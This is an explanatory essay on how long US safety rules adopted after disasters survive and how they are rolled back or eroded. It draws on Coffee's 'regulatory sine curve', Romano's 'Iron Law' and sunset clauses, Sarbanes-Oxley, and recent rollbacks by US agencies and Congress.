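# How long regulation passed after disasters lasts, and how it is rolled back

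## What it means for a rule to last

A post-disaster rule is a law, regulation or agency reform that a government adopts mainly in response to a particular accident or crisis. *Disaster-Born Safety Rules Topple With Others in Trump Rollback* (Natter and Dlouhy, Bloomberg, 2019) reported that US agencies were relaxing four sets of such rules at about the same time. The rules followed the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, the Fukushima nuclear meltdown in Japan in 2011, and the explosions of an oil train in Quebec and a fertilizer plant in West, Texas, in 2013.

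The story, which Claims Journal reprinted, included two explanations for the rollbacks. Amit Narang of Public Citizen, a watchdog group, saw "a clear pattern" of targeting rules written in response to major disasters. Dan Bosch of the American Action Forum, a Republican-aligned think tank, said that some of the rollbacks "come with the wisdom of time", after regulators had gone further than they needed to. Four cases are too few to show which explanation is right. The reporters picked rules that agencies had weakened, so the list doesn't show how many other rules were left alone. The four rules had not disappeared either. In several cases the agency removed a few demanding provisions and kept the rest.

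How often do governments later weaken, repeal or stop enforcing the rules they adopt after disasters, and why do some of those rules survive? These questions now also matter to people who forecast the course of artificial intelligence. Some of them assume that a serious AI incident will raise caution, meaning the degree to which governments and developers slow down or add safeguards because they perceive risk. The incident's effect then depends on how long caution stays raised.

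*The Quest for Durability*, the opening chapter of a book on European climate policy, separates three parts of a policy that can last: its instruments (such as a tax or an inspection requirement), its goals, and its outcomes. A rule's instrument can stay in place for decades while the outcome disappears. Scholars have not agreed on how long a policy must last to count as durable, though many use one electoral cycle, which is a low bar for a safety rule.

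### The layers of a reform

A reform usually has several layers. Congress passes a statute, an agency writes detailed regulations under it, the government may create or reorganize an office to administer them, and inspectors have to visit the plants. Different people can undo each layer, at very different speeds. The details vary by country, and what follows describes the United States.

A statute is the hardest layer to remove, because repealing it takes another act of Congress. Both chambers have to pass the repeal, and the president has to sign it or two-thirds of each chamber has to override a veto. In the Senate, a minority can hold up most bills unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate. Congress can also use a statute to protect regulations made under it. Bowers and Sheffner, in *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* (2021), a guide for members of Congress, give the example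 of the Consumer Product Safety Act, which lets the safety commission revoke one of its own product rules only if it finds that the rule is not reasonably necessary to deal with an unreasonable risk of injury. But Congress can also remove a regulation directly. In May 2017 it annulled a transport-planning rule that two agencies had issued the previous December.

Most of the technical content of a safety reform is in agency regulations. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency that wants a new regulation generally has to publish a proposal, take public comments, answer the significant ones and publish a final rule, which normally takes effect at least 30 days later. The agency has to follow the same process, called notice-and-comment rulemaking, to repeal or amend a regulation, and opponents can then challenge the result in court.

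Courts expect an agency to justify repealing a rule. In the *State Farm* case of 1983, the Supreme Court rejected the repeal of a rule that made carmakers fit passive restraints, because the road-safety agency had not addressed the benefits of airbags or its own earlier finding that such restraints saved lives. As Bowers and Sheffner explain it, the test is not especially severe. An agency need not prove that the new policy is better than the old one, but it must show that the statute permits the change and that there are good reasons for it, explain why it now rejects facts it once relied on, and weigh the interests of people who have planned around the old policy. For a post-disaster rule, the requirement about facts may be the hardest to meet, since the rule is often based on an accident investigation. In 2020 a federal court in California struck down a repeal by the Bureau of Land Management,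 which manages federal land, because the bureau had ignored the independent reviews that led to the rule.

Adopting or repealing a rule takes time, though repeal seems to take less. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), a study by Congress's auditors, found that rulemaking took about four years on average, but it covered only 16 cases, which ranged from about one year to nearly fourteen. American Action Forum's *Is Deregulation Faster than Regulation?* (2017) measures from a later point, when a rule first appears in the government's published agenda. By that measure, 165 costly Obama-era rules took an average of 2.3 years, and 16 rules that cut costs took 1.5. The gap may not apply to post-disaster rules, because Obama's cost-cutting rules tended to be technical or paperwork changes that drew few comments, and repealing a rule adopted after a famous accident would probably meet more opposition.

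Congress can cancel recent regulations much more quickly under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. It needs only a simple majority, not 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature, but it must act within 60 legislative days of receiving the regulation. If Congress adjourns before the 60 days are up, the full period starts again in the next session, so a new president's party can cancel what the old administration finished in its last months. The agency may not issue a rule that is "substantially the same" unless Congress authorizes it. *3 years vs. 48 days*, from the Center for Progressive Reform, which opposes these repeals, covers 15 rules that Congress cancelled early in the first Trump administration. Agencies had spent an average of about three years writing these rules, and Congress took an average of 48 days to remove them.

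Congress used the Congressional Review Act once in its first 20 years, 16 times in 2017, three times in 2021 and 22 times in 2025, for a total of 42, according to Ballotpedia's *Trump signs more Congressional Review Act resolutions in 2025* (2025). Nine of the 22 resolutions in 2025 overturned actions that the Biden administration had never submitted to Congress because it did not regard them as rules. The oldest dated from 2022. The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026), co-written by President Biden's former head of regulatory review, argues that applying the act to such actions breaks the law and has no logical stopping point. Congress still cannot use the act against an ordinary regulation that was submitted on time once the review window has closed, but it may be able to use it against a land plan or waiver of any age that was never submitted.

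Agencies may skip notice and comment for "good cause", which courts have traditionally treated as an exception for emergencies. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) describes how agencies have stretched that exception. In July 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) pushed back the deadlines in its methane standards for oil and gas sites with an interim final rule, which takes effect at once and invites comments afterwards. Environmental groups sued, but EPA issued a final version in December and the court dismissed the case against the interim rule as moot. In July 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington also dismissed as moot a challenge to a delay for steel plants, because it could provide "no meaningful relief" even if EPA had lacked good cause. An agency can therefore delay a rule for months without any court ruling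 on whether it was lawful to skip notice and comment.

EPA has also tried to get rid of a rule through the courts. In November 2025 it stopped defending its 2024 limit on fine-particle pollution and joined the challengers in asking the judges to strike it down. By early 2026, courts had turned down similar requests from agencies in two other cases, so this route looks less dependable than the interim rule.

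How easily an agency's structure can be changed depends on who created it. If a statute sets up an office, changing it generally takes an act of Congress (Congressional Research Service, *Executive Branch Reorganization*, 2017). Presidents once had a fast-track power to reorganize agencies, but it lapsed at the end of 1984. If a cabinet secretary set up the office by order, a later secretary can reverse it by order in a day. In July 2026, the Interior secretary's order *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* merged two offshore bureaus that an earlier secretary had separated after Deepwater Horizon. The order took effect immediately and left the regulations in force.

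Enforcement is the easiest layer to weaken and often the hardest for outsiders to see. An agency can grant waivers, move inspectors to other work or bring fewer cases. Some statutes also let the president waive requirements. Under the Clean Air Act, he can exempt plants from toxic-emission standards for two years if the technology to comply is not available and national security calls for it. According to Hart-Curran and Kranz, no president used that clause before 2025. Its use for coke ovens shows that these conditions may constrain a president very little. In July 2025 EPA delayed new standards for the ovens, calling them infeasible, then withdrew the delay because it no longer expected serious compliance problems. In November President Trump exempted all the coke plants anyway, saying the technology was unproven.

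Congress can also weaken a rule less visibly, by denying money to enforce it. The 2020 appropriations act left the standards of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the workplace-safety regulator, in place but barred the agency from spending anything to enforce them on farms with ten or fewer employees and no temporary labor camp.

### Rollback, erosion and drift

Rollback is the deliberate, formal weakening of a rule by repeal, amendment or replacement. Erosion is any loss of a rule's practical force, including through rollback, delay, waivers, staff cuts and non-enforcement. Policy drift occurs when a rule loses effect because circumstances change while its text stays the same.

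Suppose a ferry sinks and the transport ministry orders a yearly hull inspection for every ferry over 500 tonnes. If the ministry later amends the order to require an inspection every three years, that is a rollback. If the order stays the same but the ministry lets the number of inspectors fall from forty to ten, and most ferries wait three years for an inspection, the rule has eroded without being rolled back. If operators replace their big ferries with fast boats of 400 tonnes, so that most passengers now travel on vessels the order doesn't cover, the rule has drifted.

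Galvin and Hacker, in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (2020), trace drift to a failure to update a policy as circumstances change. That failure can be deliberate. For example, ferry operators who could not get a rule repealed soon after a sinking may be satisfied with blocking every proposal to lower its 500-tonne threshold. Galvin and Hacker distinguish drift from cases in which officials reinterpret an ambiguous rule. A reinterpretation that weakens the rule counts as erosion.

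The distinction affects what researchers can count. A rollback leaves a dated document, but staff cuts may appear only as a line in a budget, and drift may leave no record at all. Repeal statistics will therefore tend to overstate how much protection survives. They can also understate it if they include amendments that tighten a rule or fix a badly drafted clause.

### Hazard rates, survival curves and half-lives

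Researchers who study how long laws last borrow their tools from the study of human mortality. The hazard rate is the chance that someone repeals or weakens a rule still in force during the next period, here a year. If a government adopts 100 rules in the same year and the hazard is 10 percent, 90 remain after the first year and 81 after the second. The survival curve plots the share that remain at each age. For a constant hazard *h*, that share after *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*. The half-life is the time until only half the rules remain. It equals ln 0.5 ÷ ln(1 − *h*), or 6.6 years at 10 percent.

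The hazard can change as a rule ages. Suppose another 100 rules have a hazard of 20 percent in each of their first two years, 10 percent in each of the next two, and 2 percent a year after that.

| Years since adoption | Rules left, steady 10% hazard | Rules left, falling hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 81 | 64 |
| 4 | 66 | 52 |
| 6 | 53 | 50 |
| 10 | 35 | 46 |
| 20 | 12 | 38 |

A half-life alone is a poor predictor of how many rules survive in the long run. The two groups have similar half-lives, 6.6 and 5.8 years, but after 20 years about three times as many rules survive in the group with the falling hazard.

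The hazard for a group of rules may fall over time because each rule becomes more secure with age, for instance as firms adapt to it, or because the weak rules go early and leave the strong ones behind. If 50 rules face a hazard of 20 percent every year and another 50 face 2 percent, the hazard for the whole group starts at 11 percent and falls to about 4.5 percent by the tenth year, although no single rule has become more secure. Predicting how long a new rule will last therefore requires knowing which kind it is, and that is rarely obvious when the rule is adopted.

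Half-life can describe a fading effect as well as a group of rules. If the ferry ministry carries out 400 extra inspections in the year after the sinking, but only 200 extra inspections three years later, the half-life of the increase is three years, regardless of any change to the text of the order.

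## The view that reform fades as attention does

Many scholars expect a rule passed after a disaster to weaken once the public loses interest, because the firms that have to obey it stay attentive. John Coffee, a professor of securities law at Columbia University, has developed this idea most fully. In his 2012 article *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, he called the pattern the "Regulatory Sine Curve", after a wave that repeatedly rises and falls. He was writing about the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress's main response to the 2008 financial crisis, but he traced the pattern back to the South Sea Bubble, a London stock market crash in 1720.

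### How the curve works

Coffee starts from the economist Mancur Olson's theory that small, cohesive groups usually beat large, scattered ones in politics, even when the large group has more at stake in total. If a banking rule costs each of 20 banks $50 million a year and saves each of 100 million households $20 a year, households gain $2 billion in total and banks lose $1 billion. But a household has little reason to spend a day reading a draft regulation to protect $20, while each bank has good reason to pay lawyers to fight over $50 million. Olson called groups like these households "latent", and Coffee counts investors among them.

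A crisis upsets this balance by raising salience, the attention that the public and politicians give an issue. Voters are angry, and a politician can build a career on a subject that bored them a year earlier. Coffee calls such politicians "political entrepreneurs" because they take on the work of organizing people who would not have organized themselves. Coffee (2018) argued in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* that democratic majorities can defeat the financial industry only at these moments.

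The anger then subsides, often before the new law has had much effect. Agencies still have to write the detailed regulations, and the industry can comment on every draft, negotiate with the staff and sue over the result. Its lobbyists are often former regulators, whose approach Coffee expects to be "friendly, helpful and well-informed". No group with similar money lobbies for the other side. In his 2012 article, Coffee says agencies then implement the law more and more equivocally and enforce it tepidly, until Congress starts to cut back the statute. Lobbyists can ask for a higher size threshold or a narrower definition instead of repeal, which might regain the public's attention.

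Rules against systemic risk, the danger that one large failure will set off many others, have even less political support than investor protection in general. Pension funds, unions and plaintiffs' lawyers normally represent investors, and they have some influence, though less money than the banks. On systemic risk they may side with the industry, because rules that make banks safer can also reduce lending, which can lead to job losses. Coffee therefore calls the prevention of systemic risk a "political orphan".

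Most people also find financial regulation hard to follow, which makes it harder to hold their attention. After Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme, Coffee wrote, nobody could have proposed repealing the regulation of mutual funds. Yet the financial industry lobbied successfully over how large a bank must be before it faces stricter supervision, a question most voters have no feelings about.

*Why Financial Regulation Keeps Falling Short*, a post on Columbia Law School's blog, lists industry influence and fading memory as two separate explanations for weak financial rules. Coffee's argument needs both. Industry lobbies all the time, so lobbying alone can't explain why Congress passes a strict law one year and loosens it ten years later. But industry influence is still part of the explanation, because forgetting doesn't give anyone a reason to push for looser rules.

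### The issue-attention cycle

Coffee cites the economist Anthony Downs for the idea that attention rises and falls in a regular way. In 1972 Downs described an "issue-attention cycle", using concern about the environment as his example. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) lists its five stages. At first only experts and campaigners worry about a problem. Then some event alarms the public, which becomes enthusiastic about solving the problem. People gradually realize what a solution would cost, and their interest declines. In the last stage the issue enters what Downs, as quoted by Cahn, called "a twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest".

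Downs thinks people lose enthusiasm for reform partly because they learn what it costs, so a government that later relaxes a rule may be doing roughly what voters now want. Coffee thinks people just stop paying attention. Downs's own example, the environment, seems to fit Coffee's account better. Resources for the Future's *Environment an enduring concern*, a review of about a decade of polling, found that people had largely stopped naming pollution when asked for the country's biggest problems, but that support for environmental protection had lasted. Voters can evidently keep favoring a rule after they stop paying attention to it.

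*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* also gave a reason to doubt that reform declines as far as attention does. Governments tend to create and reorganize agencies when public concern is at or just past its peak, and those agencies keep their staff and legal powers after interest falls. They also have their own reasons to carry on.

### What happened to Sarbanes-Oxley

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is Coffee's main completed example. Congress passed it after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise auditors because the profession's own bodies had failed to maintain the quality of audits, according to the law professor John Coates's testimony to a House subcommittee (Coates 2025). Section 404 covers internal controls, the procedures a company uses to catch errors and fraud in its accounts.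 Section 404(a) requires managers to assess those controls every year, and Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to "attest to, and report on" the managers' assessment.

Regulators first made section 404(b) stricter than its text. In 2004 the PCAOB issued a standard that turned the attestation into a full audit of the controls, and Coffee called the industry's reaction "swift and hostile". Small companies complained most, since the cost was large relative to their size. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets and oversees the PCAOB, repeatedly postponed section 404(b) for companies with a market value below $75 million. In 2006 the PCAOB proposed a lighter standard, which it later adopted. The federal office that represents small businesses also wrote to both regulators to report what it had heard at a roundtable on the drafts (SBA Office of Advocacy,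 2007).

Congress then changed the statute twice. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act made the exemption for companies below $75 million permanent. In April 2012 President Obama signed the Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act, which exempted newly public companies with annual revenue under $1 billion from section 404(b) for up to five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2012). Supporters said the cost of regulation was keeping small companies off the stock market. *Gone With the Wind* (2013), another post on the Columbia blog, countered that Congress had believed "hasty research" from task forces and bar groups that wanted deregulation. Coffee sees the JOBS Act as the turning point after which almost every change in US financial regulation loosened the rules. A Democratic president signed the act, which is consistent with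 Coffee's view that the decline doesn't depend on one party or one election.

In May 2026 the SEC proposed a much larger cut. Under its plan, only companies in the top size class would still need the auditor's attestation. The threshold for that class would rise from $700 million to $2 billion of public float (the value of shares held by outside investors), and companies would have to be public for five years instead of one before entering it, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*. Foley & Lardner's *SEC Proposes Reforms to Filer Status Categories and Expanded Disclosure Accommodations* reports the SEC's estimate that 1,596 companies, roughly 60 percent of those now subject to section 404(b), would become exempt. The law professor George Georgiev objected in a comment letter, Georgiev (2026), that Congress had meant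 the JOBS Act exemption as a temporary on-ramp and that the SEC would make it a permanent default for about 81 percent of companies. At the end of October 2026 the plan was still a proposal.

How serious this loss would be depends on whether one counts companies or investors' money. Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework* reports the SEC's estimate that the companies in the lighter class, four-fifths of the total, account for 6.5 percent of public float. Section 404(b) would therefore stop applying to most of the companies it now covers, but those companies account for at most a fifteenth of the money that investors have at risk.

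The proposal also shows that industry was involved in the rulemaking, but not how much its involvement mattered. The National Association of Manufacturers told its members in *SEC Proposes Significant Relief for Small and Mid-Size Companies* that it had requested this type of relief in April, a month before the SEC acted. But Ho reported in *SEC Proposes Expanding Sarbanes-Oxley Auditor Attestation Exemptions, Other Reforms to Boost IPOs* that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, already had an agenda to "Make IPOs Great Again", and he might have done the same without the request.

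The PCAOB's recent record is mixed. *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the board was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate. The closure would fit Coffee's theory, since the office represented investors, who rarely lobby for themselves. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reported that the board also proposed to rescind parts of its 2024 standard on how audit firms check their own work, including a requirement that the largest firms hire an outside expert. The SEC approved an amended version of the standard in November, to take effect on December 15, according to *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* (Bramwell, 2026).

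In the same month, however, the board set up five specialist enforcement units, which Prickett (2026), in *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*, described as a way to strengthen its investigations. It also approved a $350 million budget for 2027 and a plan to aim enforcement at misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). The agency, created after a scandal 24 years ago, still inspects and punishes auditors, though it may now pursue a narrower range of cases.

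Sarbanes-Oxley is weaker evidence for the curve than it first appears. *SOX after Ten Years*, an academic review, judged the act largely intact, with significant changes only to how regulators applied section 404. At the House hearing in June 2025, Cunningham (2025) made the opposite complaint to Coffee's, that the act had "ossified into a costly compliance architecture". Coffee concedes that section 404(b) proved unduly costly for smaller companies, and his 2012 article says that flaws in reform laws usually disappear quickly in the second half of the cycle. The relaxations of 2006 to 2012 may therefore have partly corrected a mistake. Critics of crisis lawmaking, such as the legal scholar Roberta Romano, would say that the mistake was the main reason for them.

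### What the view predicts

If Coffee is right, agencies and legislators will leave a new rule mostly alone while the crisis is in the news and begin to weaken it as salience falls. The hazard rate would then start low and rise over the first few years. Coffee doesn't say how many years, and his examples vary widely. The strict audit standard of 2004 lasted about two years before the body that wrote it proposed to soften it. The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which kept commercial banks out of underwriting securities, went largely untouched for about half a century. Coffee suggests that the laws of the 1930s lasted longer because the crash of 1929 produced more vivid villains, whose misdeeds matched the reforms. This explanation is plausible, but he came up with it after the outcomes were known. Testing it would require measuring salience separately and checking whether weakening follows when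 salience drops.

The view is more definite about the order of events. Implementation and enforcement should weaken first, and the statute should be changed last. Section 404(b) roughly followed this order. The SEC delayed it, the PCAOB then adopted a softer standard, and Congress later passed exemptions. Glass-Steagall did too. The Federal Reserve loosened many of the act's restrictions in the 1980s, and Congress repealed the central ones only in 1999. If this order is general, a researcher who counts repealed statutes will date a reform's decline years too late. Repeal of a statute that inspectors were still enforcing vigorously would be evidence against the view.

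If this view is right, some rules should also fade faster than others. Rules that have the support of an organized group, or that protect victims the public can picture, should outlast rules that protect unknown people from an abstract danger. In finance, audit rules should hold up better than rules on systemic risk. Consistent with this, Coffee reported in 2018 that Dodd-Frank had been weakened unusually quickly. Outside finance, a rule that protects members of a strong union should be more likely to last than one that protects people living near the next accident.

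A new crisis should make the curve rise again, but it may bring strict rules against its own causes while leaving the weakened rules from an earlier crisis as they were. After the 2008 crisis, Congress wrote new rules for banks and mortgages, and in the same act permanently exempted the smallest companies from section 404(b).

The argument's main weakness is its evidence, a handful of cases from finance that Coffee chose already knowing how they turned out. The oldest, Parliament's ban on joint-stock companies without a royal charter after the South Sea Bubble, fits poorly. Coffee attributes the ban to an infuriated legislature, but he adds in a footnote that the South Sea Company supported it to shut out competitors. The ban also lasted until the age of the railways rather than fading with the public's anger.

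Finance may also be unusual. Almost everyone likes easy credit, so banks can offer voters something in return for looser rules, while it isn't obvious what the owner of a chemical plant could offer people living nearby. Even within finance, fading attention leaves a lot unexplained. US banks and asset managers went through the same crisis and the same loss of public interest afterwards, but James (2022), in *Ideas, Learning, and Reputation*, found that the stringency of their regulation between 2008 and 2018 varied between the two industries and over time. He attributed the variation to regulators' ideas about their role and their concern for their reputation.

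A further problem is that any reform still in force can be described as one that has not faded yet. Coffee acknowledged in 2018 that Europe's post-crisis rules, which had held up better than America's, might just be at an earlier point on the curve. A fair test would set a time limit in advance and start from a list of laws made when they were passed, including those that nobody later tried to weaken.

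## The view that crisis laws are hasty and too hard to undo

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, has the opposite worry to Coffee's. She thinks Congress writes financial laws badly in a crisis and then takes too long to fix them, so mistakes stay in force and new rules pile up on old ones. She calls this the "Iron Law" of financial regulation. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) treats her theory as the leading example of a school that sees such statutes as ill-conceived "bubble laws". If Romano is right, the long survival of a post-disaster rule may be a failure, and weakening the rule may be an improvement.

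### The links of the Iron Law

Romano (2014) argues in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* that a crisis makes Congress act before anyone knows what went wrong, so it turns to ready-made proposals that often fit the problem poorly. In this account, the resulting law inevitably has flaws, and checks and balances make it hard to revise.

On this view, legislators who want to be re-elected act quickly because, when the press and the public demand action, passing a law is easier to defend than waiting for an investigation to finish. Romano argues that Congress knows least during a crisis, which Coffee sees as the public's one chance to beat the industry.

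With no time to design a remedy, Congress adopts one that is already available, often from people who have promoted it for years. For example, Romano writes in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* that Congress took the Sarbanes-Oxley rule on internal controls from a 1991 law, which made banks send their examiners a report on internal controls with an auditor's attestation. Nobody tried to estimate what the same requirement would cost public companies of every size and type. Sarbanes-Oxley also required audit committees made up of independent directors. In *Quack Corporate Governance*, Romano (2005) found four studies of whether such committees were associated with better company performance, and none found any relation. Performance is a slightly unfair test, since an audit committee's main job is to catch bad accounting, but she also found little support for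 the idea that the act's mandates reduce audit failures.

Romano thinks flaws in financial rules are inevitable because markets keep changing and firms respond to each new rule in ways that alter the risk. More time and expertise don't prevent these flaws. Central bankers and regulators negotiate the Basel accords, the international rules on bank capital, over several years and with little press attention. Yet the accords favored residential mortgages, which encouraged banks around the world to buy the assets at the center of the 2008 crisis. This example supports Romano's case for reviewing rules later, but it weakens her case against haste because the Basel negotiators weren't rushed.

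The last part of the argument is that these laws are hard to revise. A repeal needs floor time as well as votes, and Congress has little floor time and prefers to move on to new subjects. Romano says it took 11 years to make fairly small changes to the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, and decades to repeal the main restrictions in Glass-Steagall, despite substantial agreement that both laws had problems. Firms that have already paid to comply may also stop pushing for repeal, since the cost keeps out new competitors. Romano (2024), in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, quotes Lloyd Blankfein, then head of Goldman Sachs, describing heavy regulation as "a bit of a moat" around the bank's business.

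The argument is probably weaker outside finance. A bank can design a new product to get around a rule, but a chemical plant or an oil well is harder to redesign. Investigators can also often establish why a plant or well exploded.

### Evidence of a ratchet

Romano's 2024 article tests whether crises increase regulation. She took 25 important banking laws from 1927 to 2010 and classified ten as crisis-driven because Congress passed them during a banking crisis or within two years of its end. She then counted words that impose constraints, such as "shall", "must" and "prohibited". The crisis-driven laws contained an average of 1,220 of these words, compared with 339 in the other laws.

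She also counted the same words in federal banking regulations from 1915 to 2015. The total rose through most of the century. It fell most in the late 1990s, when Congress passed several deregulatory laws, but within three years of the low point it had exceeded its old peak. Romano concludes that this pattern contradicts Coffee's sine curve.

Crises differed in their effect, and they were not the only cause of growth. Constraining words increased by about 12 percent a year around the Great Depression and 11 percent around the 2008 crisis, but by only 2.4 percent around the savings-and-loan crisis of 1984 to 1991, although Congress passed six important laws in response. They also increased by about 10 percent a year from 1961 to 1976, when there was no banking crisis. Romano also found that regulation grew faster in the year or two after crisis laws than after other laws, but she reports that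 this result is not statistically significant in some tests when she measures the change differently.

Word counts are a rough guide to how strict a rule is. Romano also measures complexity by counting conditional terms such as "except" and "unless". When Congress exempts small companies from a rule, it adds a condition, so loosening the rule can register as more regulation. The counts also don't reflect when an agency stops enforcing a rule. Romano answers that banking regulators often impose new demands through enforcement without writing a rule, so the text may understate regulation. She adds that the counts correlate with an index based on what firms spend on compliance staff.

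Even if the measure were perfect, a growing total would not show that individual rules last. If agencies adopt 100 rules after each crisis and repeal 60 of them before the next, the total rises by 40 each time, even though most of the new rules are repealed. So Romano's ratchet and Coffee's decay could both be real. Her data also end in 2015, before most of the weakening of Dodd-Frank.

### Sunset clauses

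Romano's main remedy is the sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature passes it again. She would put one in every financial law that Congress passes in a crisis, set to take effect after five or six years. The law would also set the criteria for judging it. For Dodd-Frank, she suggests asking whether banks had become safer and whether small businesses were paying more for credit. A panel of outside experts would study the evidence and recommend repeal, renewal or revision. If congressional committees did nothing, each chamber would automatically vote on the recommendation.

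In most reviews a program continues if nobody acts, but under a sunset clause it expires. Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, proposed a similar review of federal programs but rejected automatic expiry because a minority in Congress could end a program just by blocking the vote to renew it. Romano would keep the expiry date but limit debate so that a minority of senators couldn't block the vote.

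Sunset reviews do not usually end in repeal. In the late 1970s, 35 state legislatures adopted them for their agencies. The reviews closed some agencies, though no major ones, and improved how others worked. Several states later dropped the reviews because legislators lacked the time. In 1974, Congress created the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, with an expiry date that it has kept extending. Romano concedes that research on sunset reviews is limited and mostly qualitative.

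Coffee objects that a review would give the industry a second chance after the public has stopped paying attention. He also thinks sunsets are unnecessary, because agencies and legislators usually trim overbroad rules fairly quickly. Romano replies that unions, public pension funds and plaintiffs' lawyers lobby all the time, not only in crises, and that businesses often disagree among themselves, as large and small companies did over Sarbanes-Oxley. She adds that if agencies are as close to the industry as Coffee says, congressional hearings, which the press covers, should be harder to capture than agency rulemaking. She also argues that Coffee can't claim both that business dominates the agencies and that the agencies fix bad laws properly.

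This last reply is less damaging than it sounds. An agency that listens mainly to industry will tend to remove costly protections as well as costly mistakes, because firms dislike both. The point about hearings holds only if someone watches them, and Romano expects that voters will probably have moved on to other concerns by the time of the review. That is partly why she wants a panel and a forced vote. These would make legislators take a position, but many voters might not notice.

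The timing of a five-year review also favors critics of the rule. Romano counts three banking crises in the United States since 1915, so most reviews would come before another crisis had tested the law. The panel would have several years of data on costs but only indirect evidence of benefits, such as how much capital banks hold. Romano cites this mismatch between immediate costs and distant benefits in explaining why regulators hesitate to tighten rules, but the mismatch would also push a review toward loosening them. Her proposal would sharply raise the chance that a law ends in its fifth or sixth year.

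Congress rarely attaches sunset clauses to crisis laws, and Romano thinks the main reason is that the majority that passes a law doesn't want a later majority to decide whether to keep it. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which expanded police powers after the September 11 attacks, included one because enough members of both parties were uneasy about the law.

### Policy regret and recalibration

Lori Bennear, an environmental economist at Duke University, studies the complaint that governments did too little before a crisis, whereas Romano worries about their doing too much afterward. In *Economic analysis, risk regulation, and the dynamics of policy regret*, Bennear (2017) uses "policy regret" to mean the feeling after a crisis that decision-makers should have recognized the danger and acted. After Hurricane Katrina, for instance, a commission found that engineers had designed New Orleans's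 levees for "standard" hurricanes and not for the most severe storms. Policy regret tends to come with an impulse to pass major reforms.

Bennear asks whether economic analysis makes such regret more or less likely. Since 1981, presidents have required agencies to compare the costs and benefits of their most expensive regulations. For rare disasters, the result can depend almost entirely on a probability that nobody knows well. Suppose a rule costs $100 million a year and would prevent an accident that does $10 billion of damage. If the accident would otherwise happen once in 50 years on average, the rule prevents an expected $200 million of damage a year. If it would happen once in 200 years, the figure is only $50 million. Without the rule, the chance of 20 years with no accident is 67 percent in the first case and 90 percent in the second, so 20 quiet years do little to show which estimate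 is right. A government that drops the rule after such a period may be removing an excessive regulation or one it will later regret losing.

Bennear's chapter appears in *Policy Shock* (edited by Balleisen, Bennear, Krawiec and Wiener, 2017), a book with ten case studies of offshore oil, nuclear power and finance in the United States, Europe and Japan. The editors see crises as occasions for governments to adjust regulation, because a disaster can reveal new evidence about a risk or change how people judge it. A stricter rule may therefore reflect a better estimate of the danger rather than panic.

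The responses in the book range from cosmetic measures that hide inaction to new disclosure requirements, reorganized agencies and tighter standards. The concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017), adds that some disasters may produce no significant regulatory change, and gives Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as possible examples. Romano's claim that Congress always responds may therefore hold for banking crises but not for disasters in general. The book can't show how often governments respond, because its editors mostly chose cases in which regulation did change.

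The editors also propose permanent expert bodies that investigate the causes of crises and recommend policy, which is a different remedy from Romano's. In *Recalibrating Risk*, Wiener (2014) calls this "preparing to learn" from a crisis and lists such bodies alongside the temporary commissions that governments often appoint. A permanent body could start work at once, giving legislators better information before they wrote the law. It could also check the results a few years later, so the two remedies are compatible.

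### Telling correction from capture

Defenders of the 2019 rollbacks in the United States made a version of Romano's argument in an article in Carrier Management, an insurance trade publication, blaming the rules on a natural rush to regulate after a high-profile disaster. Haste is a poor explanation for at least two of the rules. The Transportation Department issued its oil-train rule two years after the Quebec explosion, and the offshore drilling rule that the Interior Department relaxed came six years after Deepwater Horizon. Dan Bosch's claim that regulators now "have more information" is more plausible and can be checked.

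A rollback may correct a flawed rule, or it may result from capture, in which an agency serves the industry it regulates at the public's expense. The best way to tell them apart is to look for new evidence about costs or risks since the agency adopted the rule. Compliance records showing costs far above the original estimate would support correction, and so would a test showing that a required device doesn't work. A few years without an accident would not, because they are likely with or without the rule. The Transportation Department cited a lack of research when it dropped a requirement for better train brakes, which is weaker evidence for correction than a failed test of the brakes would have been.

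Who asked for the change also matters. A request from industry proves little by itself, because firms know their own costs best but would complain about a good rule too. Agreement from people who gain nothing from the change is more convincing. Coffee generally opposes financial deregulation, so his concession that Sarbanes-Oxley cost small companies too much is better evidence of a mistake than a trade association's letter. An agency that rejects some of the industry's requests also looks less captured than one that grants them all.

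A third test is whether the agency kept the provisions that address the causes of the disaster, not just how many provisions it kept. When the EPA relaxed its chemical-plant rule, it kept requirements for emergency exercises and coordination with first responders, which mainly limit the harm once an accident has started. It dropped requirements for outside audits after accidents and for studies of safer technology, which were more likely to prevent accidents.

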